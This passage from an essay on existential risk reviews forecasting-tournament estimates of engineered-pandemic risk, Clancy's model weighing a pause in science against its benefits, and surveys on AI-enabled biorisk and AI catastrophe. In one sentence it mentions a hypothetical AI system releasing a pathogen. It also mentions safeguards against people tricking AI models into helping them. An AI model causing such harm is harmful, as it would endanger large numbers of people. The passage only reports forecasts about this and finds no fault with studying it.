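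Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether humanity's long survival might mislead because early humans needed a long time to become able to study their own past, in which case anyone with that ability would find a long record. If the ability arose through a single chance event, the upper bounds on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two. If extinction risk were high, the few survivors would have developed the ability unusually early and would see only a short history. A long record stops being evidence of low risk only if the ability always takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary even then, because the long wait is itself a period without extinction, and people learned of it from evidence.

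For inventions, the choice between these two views makes little difference. Even with a fixed waiting period, everything after it counts in full as evidence. By 1800 at the latest, people could have asked whether inventions destroy civilizations, and almost all patents date from after that. The rule of three's upper bound for a million patents would therefore stay close to 3 in a million. Only someone who restricts the reference class to people who have already survived all million patents would have to abandon this bound.

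## What forecasters expect

Researchers can ask people to estimate the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute did this on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of its biology questions were about how likely an engineered pathogen is to kill a large part of humanity, and Clancy uses the answers to weigh the dangers of science against its benefits. None of the biology questions concerned the share of discoveries that are hazardous.

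### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Eighty-nine were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments about short-run events. The other 80 were experts on various threats, 14 of them on biological risk.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups and could change their answers. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and reasons and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

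The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the long-run forecasts, so for some questions they paid people for predicting what other participants would say.

The table gives the final median forecasts that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
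|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Superforecasters thought an engineered pandemic was half as likely as a natural one by 2030, but slightly more likely by 2100. Experts thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than a natural one by all three dates they considered.

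For natural pandemics, most teams started from a historical frequency of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, which would imply a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. Both groups gave much lower final forecasts, mostly because they expected medicine to keep improving. For most questions about biological weapons, the historical frequency was zero, so those forecasts rely much more on judgement.

The organizers kept questions about even worse pandemics out of the main tournament because discussing them might have spread dangerous ideas. They asked these questions in separate surveys, and only seven biological risk experts answered the last one. Superforecasters gave a 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10 per cent of humanity by 2100, and experts gave 3 per cent. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, superforecasters gave 0.01 per cent and experts gave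 1 per cent.

The two groups therefore disagree more as the harm gets worse. Going by the ratio of the medians, which is only a rough guide, experts seem to think that about one in ten engineered pandemics that kill 1 per cent of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, while superforecasters put it at about one in 400. This is the same disagreement about the tail as in the threshold model, and neither group had any cases to settle it with.

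Two of the experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 8 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills over 80 million people by 2050, but their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by then. Laboratory accidents could explain part of the gap. Williams suggests that some experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have considered the two answers together.

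### From forecasts to yearly risks

Clancy converts these forecasts into average yearly risks. The experts' median forecasts imply a 98.78 per cent chance of no engineered pandemic of this size by 2030, and a 92 per cent chance of none by 2050. If none has happened by 2030, the chance of one by 2050 is therefore 6.9 per cent, or about 0.35 per cent a year.

| Pathogen | Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
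|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered | Domain experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered | Domain experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

In both groups, the median forecast of yearly risk from engineered pathogens rises and then falls. Clancy calls the dangerous period the "time of perils", which begins when small groups or even individuals can make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the forecasts weak evidence for it because most of the changes are small compared with the differences between forecasters. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so perhaps nobody in the tournament predicted this exact pattern.

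The forecast yearly risk falls after 2050 partly because some forecasters expected AI to have transformed or ended the world by then. When Clancy adjusts for this, the experts' forecast still drops from 0.41 per cent a year before 2050 to 0.13 per cent afterwards. He thinks scientists would respond to the danger, as they did to COVID-19, which was the subject of about 5 per cent of new papers after May 2020. The drop may also occur because people don't raise their forecasts enough when a question covers a longer period.

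### A growing risk without a growing share

These forecasts estimate the chance of catastrophe from one field. They don't count hazardous discoveries or discoveries overall, so the risk could rise whether the hazardous share rises, falls or stays the same. The table shows three made-up ways the yearly risk could double, roughly as the experts expect. In every row, each person who can use a hazardous method has a 1.8 in 10 million chance per year of causing a pandemic with it.

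| | Discoveries in biology | Hazardous methods among them | People able to use each method | Yearly risk | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.18% | 1 in 10,000 |
| More of the discoveries are hazardous | 100,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.36% | 1 in 5,000 |
| There is more research | 200,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.36% | 1 in 10,000 |
| More people can use the old methods | 200,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.36% | 1 in 20,000 |

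The forecasters' written reasons mostly fit the last row. Most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesize or modify, so more people could do it. Several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. Others doubted that many people would want a weapon that is so hard to aim. None of these arguments is about the share of new discoveries that are dangerous.

If the experts are right about the size of the danger, Clancy thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that it requires no further advances in fundamental biology. Progress in AI might then be enough to let people use research that has already been published. In that case, pausing science would not delay the time of perils at all.

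### Weighing the danger against the benefits of science

To compare the danger with the benefits, Clancy asks what would happen if science stopped for one year. The time of perils would start a year later, but people would eventually be a little poorer and less healthy than they would otherwise have been.

He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Everyone alive in that period has an extra chance d of dying each year. Without the pause, the child lives through one more dangerous year, and a child who dies in it will never have children. The parent therefore has a chance d of losing two lives, the child's and the grandchild's. The benefits of the year of science arrive late, so only the grandchild gets them. Higher income makes the grandchild's life 0.125 per cent better, and better health adds 0.261 per cent. Costs and benefits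 are equal when

2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which gives a break-even d of about 0.19 per cent a year.

In the full model, the benefits of research take 74 years to reach the average person, while the time of perils starts in 15 years. There is also a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer predict the future. The break-even is 0.15 per cent, or 0.13 per cent if health gains slow down over time.

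The forecasts are well below the break-even level. Clancy assumes that pandemics killing 1 to 10 per cent of humanity kill 2 per cent on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20 per cent. The time of perils then adds 0.0021 per cent to yearly mortality by the superforecasters' estimates and 0.0385 per cent by the experts'. The experts' figure is a quarter of the break-even level, but Clancy reckons it is still like having an extra pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years.

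In the version with slowing health gains and no time of perils, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The multiple falls to 68 with the superforecasters' estimates and to 48 with the experts'.

Extinction changes the calculation because it would also destroy everything that might come after the present era. Clancy measures that future in years of today's worldwide wellbeing. A pause is better if the future is worth more than about 100 to 500 such years under the experts' estimates, or more than about 19,000 to 91,000 under the superforecasters'. The groups differ about 20-fold on yearly mortality and about 140-fold on yearly extinction risk, but only the disagreement about extinction risk can change whether a pause is better.

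### Which group to believe

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much over months of argument. They suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, gave lower estimates of risk. Among experts, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1 per cent, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 32 per cent. But if most participants gave low forecasts, anyone who did the same could have predicted the others well just by assuming that others agreed with them.

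General pessimism may also have affected the answers. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance of a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 per cent. Danger from AI would not obviously make such a disaster more likely. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. Recruitment may have added to this, since the organizers found some experts through groups that work on existential risk. In Williams's discussion with readers, the team says it expects its biological risk experts to be more worried than the field as a whole.

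Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate overall on the questions answered so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. People who did well on these questions didn't tend to hold any particular view of the long-run risks.

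The long-run forecasts are almost impossible to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that surviving until 2100 would hardly show whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent had been the better estimate of the risk from AI. Likewise, if no engineered pathogen has killed 1 per cent of humanity by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 4 per cent over the experts' 10.25 per cent by only 1.07 to 1.

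### How AI has changed the forecasts

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. So no simple rule would correct their forecasts of other technologies.

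The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. This estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

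When the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, not the 1.5 per cent implied by the earlier answers to the hypothetical question. Not all the respondents were the same, but the result suggests that people who predict a fivefold rise under a hypothetical may not raise their forecasts that much once it comes true.

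The second survey accompanied a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second to complete all three main tasks. In the trial, 6.6 per cent of the first group and 5.2 per cent of the second did so. Virologists overestimated the novices most. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median forecast for a 2028 outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Newer models could produce such a result.

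Safeguards affect the forecasts about as much as AI does. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with protection against people tricking AI models into helping them and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Forecasts about AI itself vary greatly with the question asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 per cent. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and the list included gradual harms such as unemployment.

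The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a much higher threshold, the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's estimate, in mid-2026, of the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

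In the rapid scenario, the risk is about 0.2 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year after that, converted in the same way as the pandemic forecasts.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, this would be an effect of speed. But the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes. In the slow one it is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The fivefold difference in risk by 2100 therefore combines the effects of faster progress and more advanced AI, and the forecasts don't show how much each contributes.
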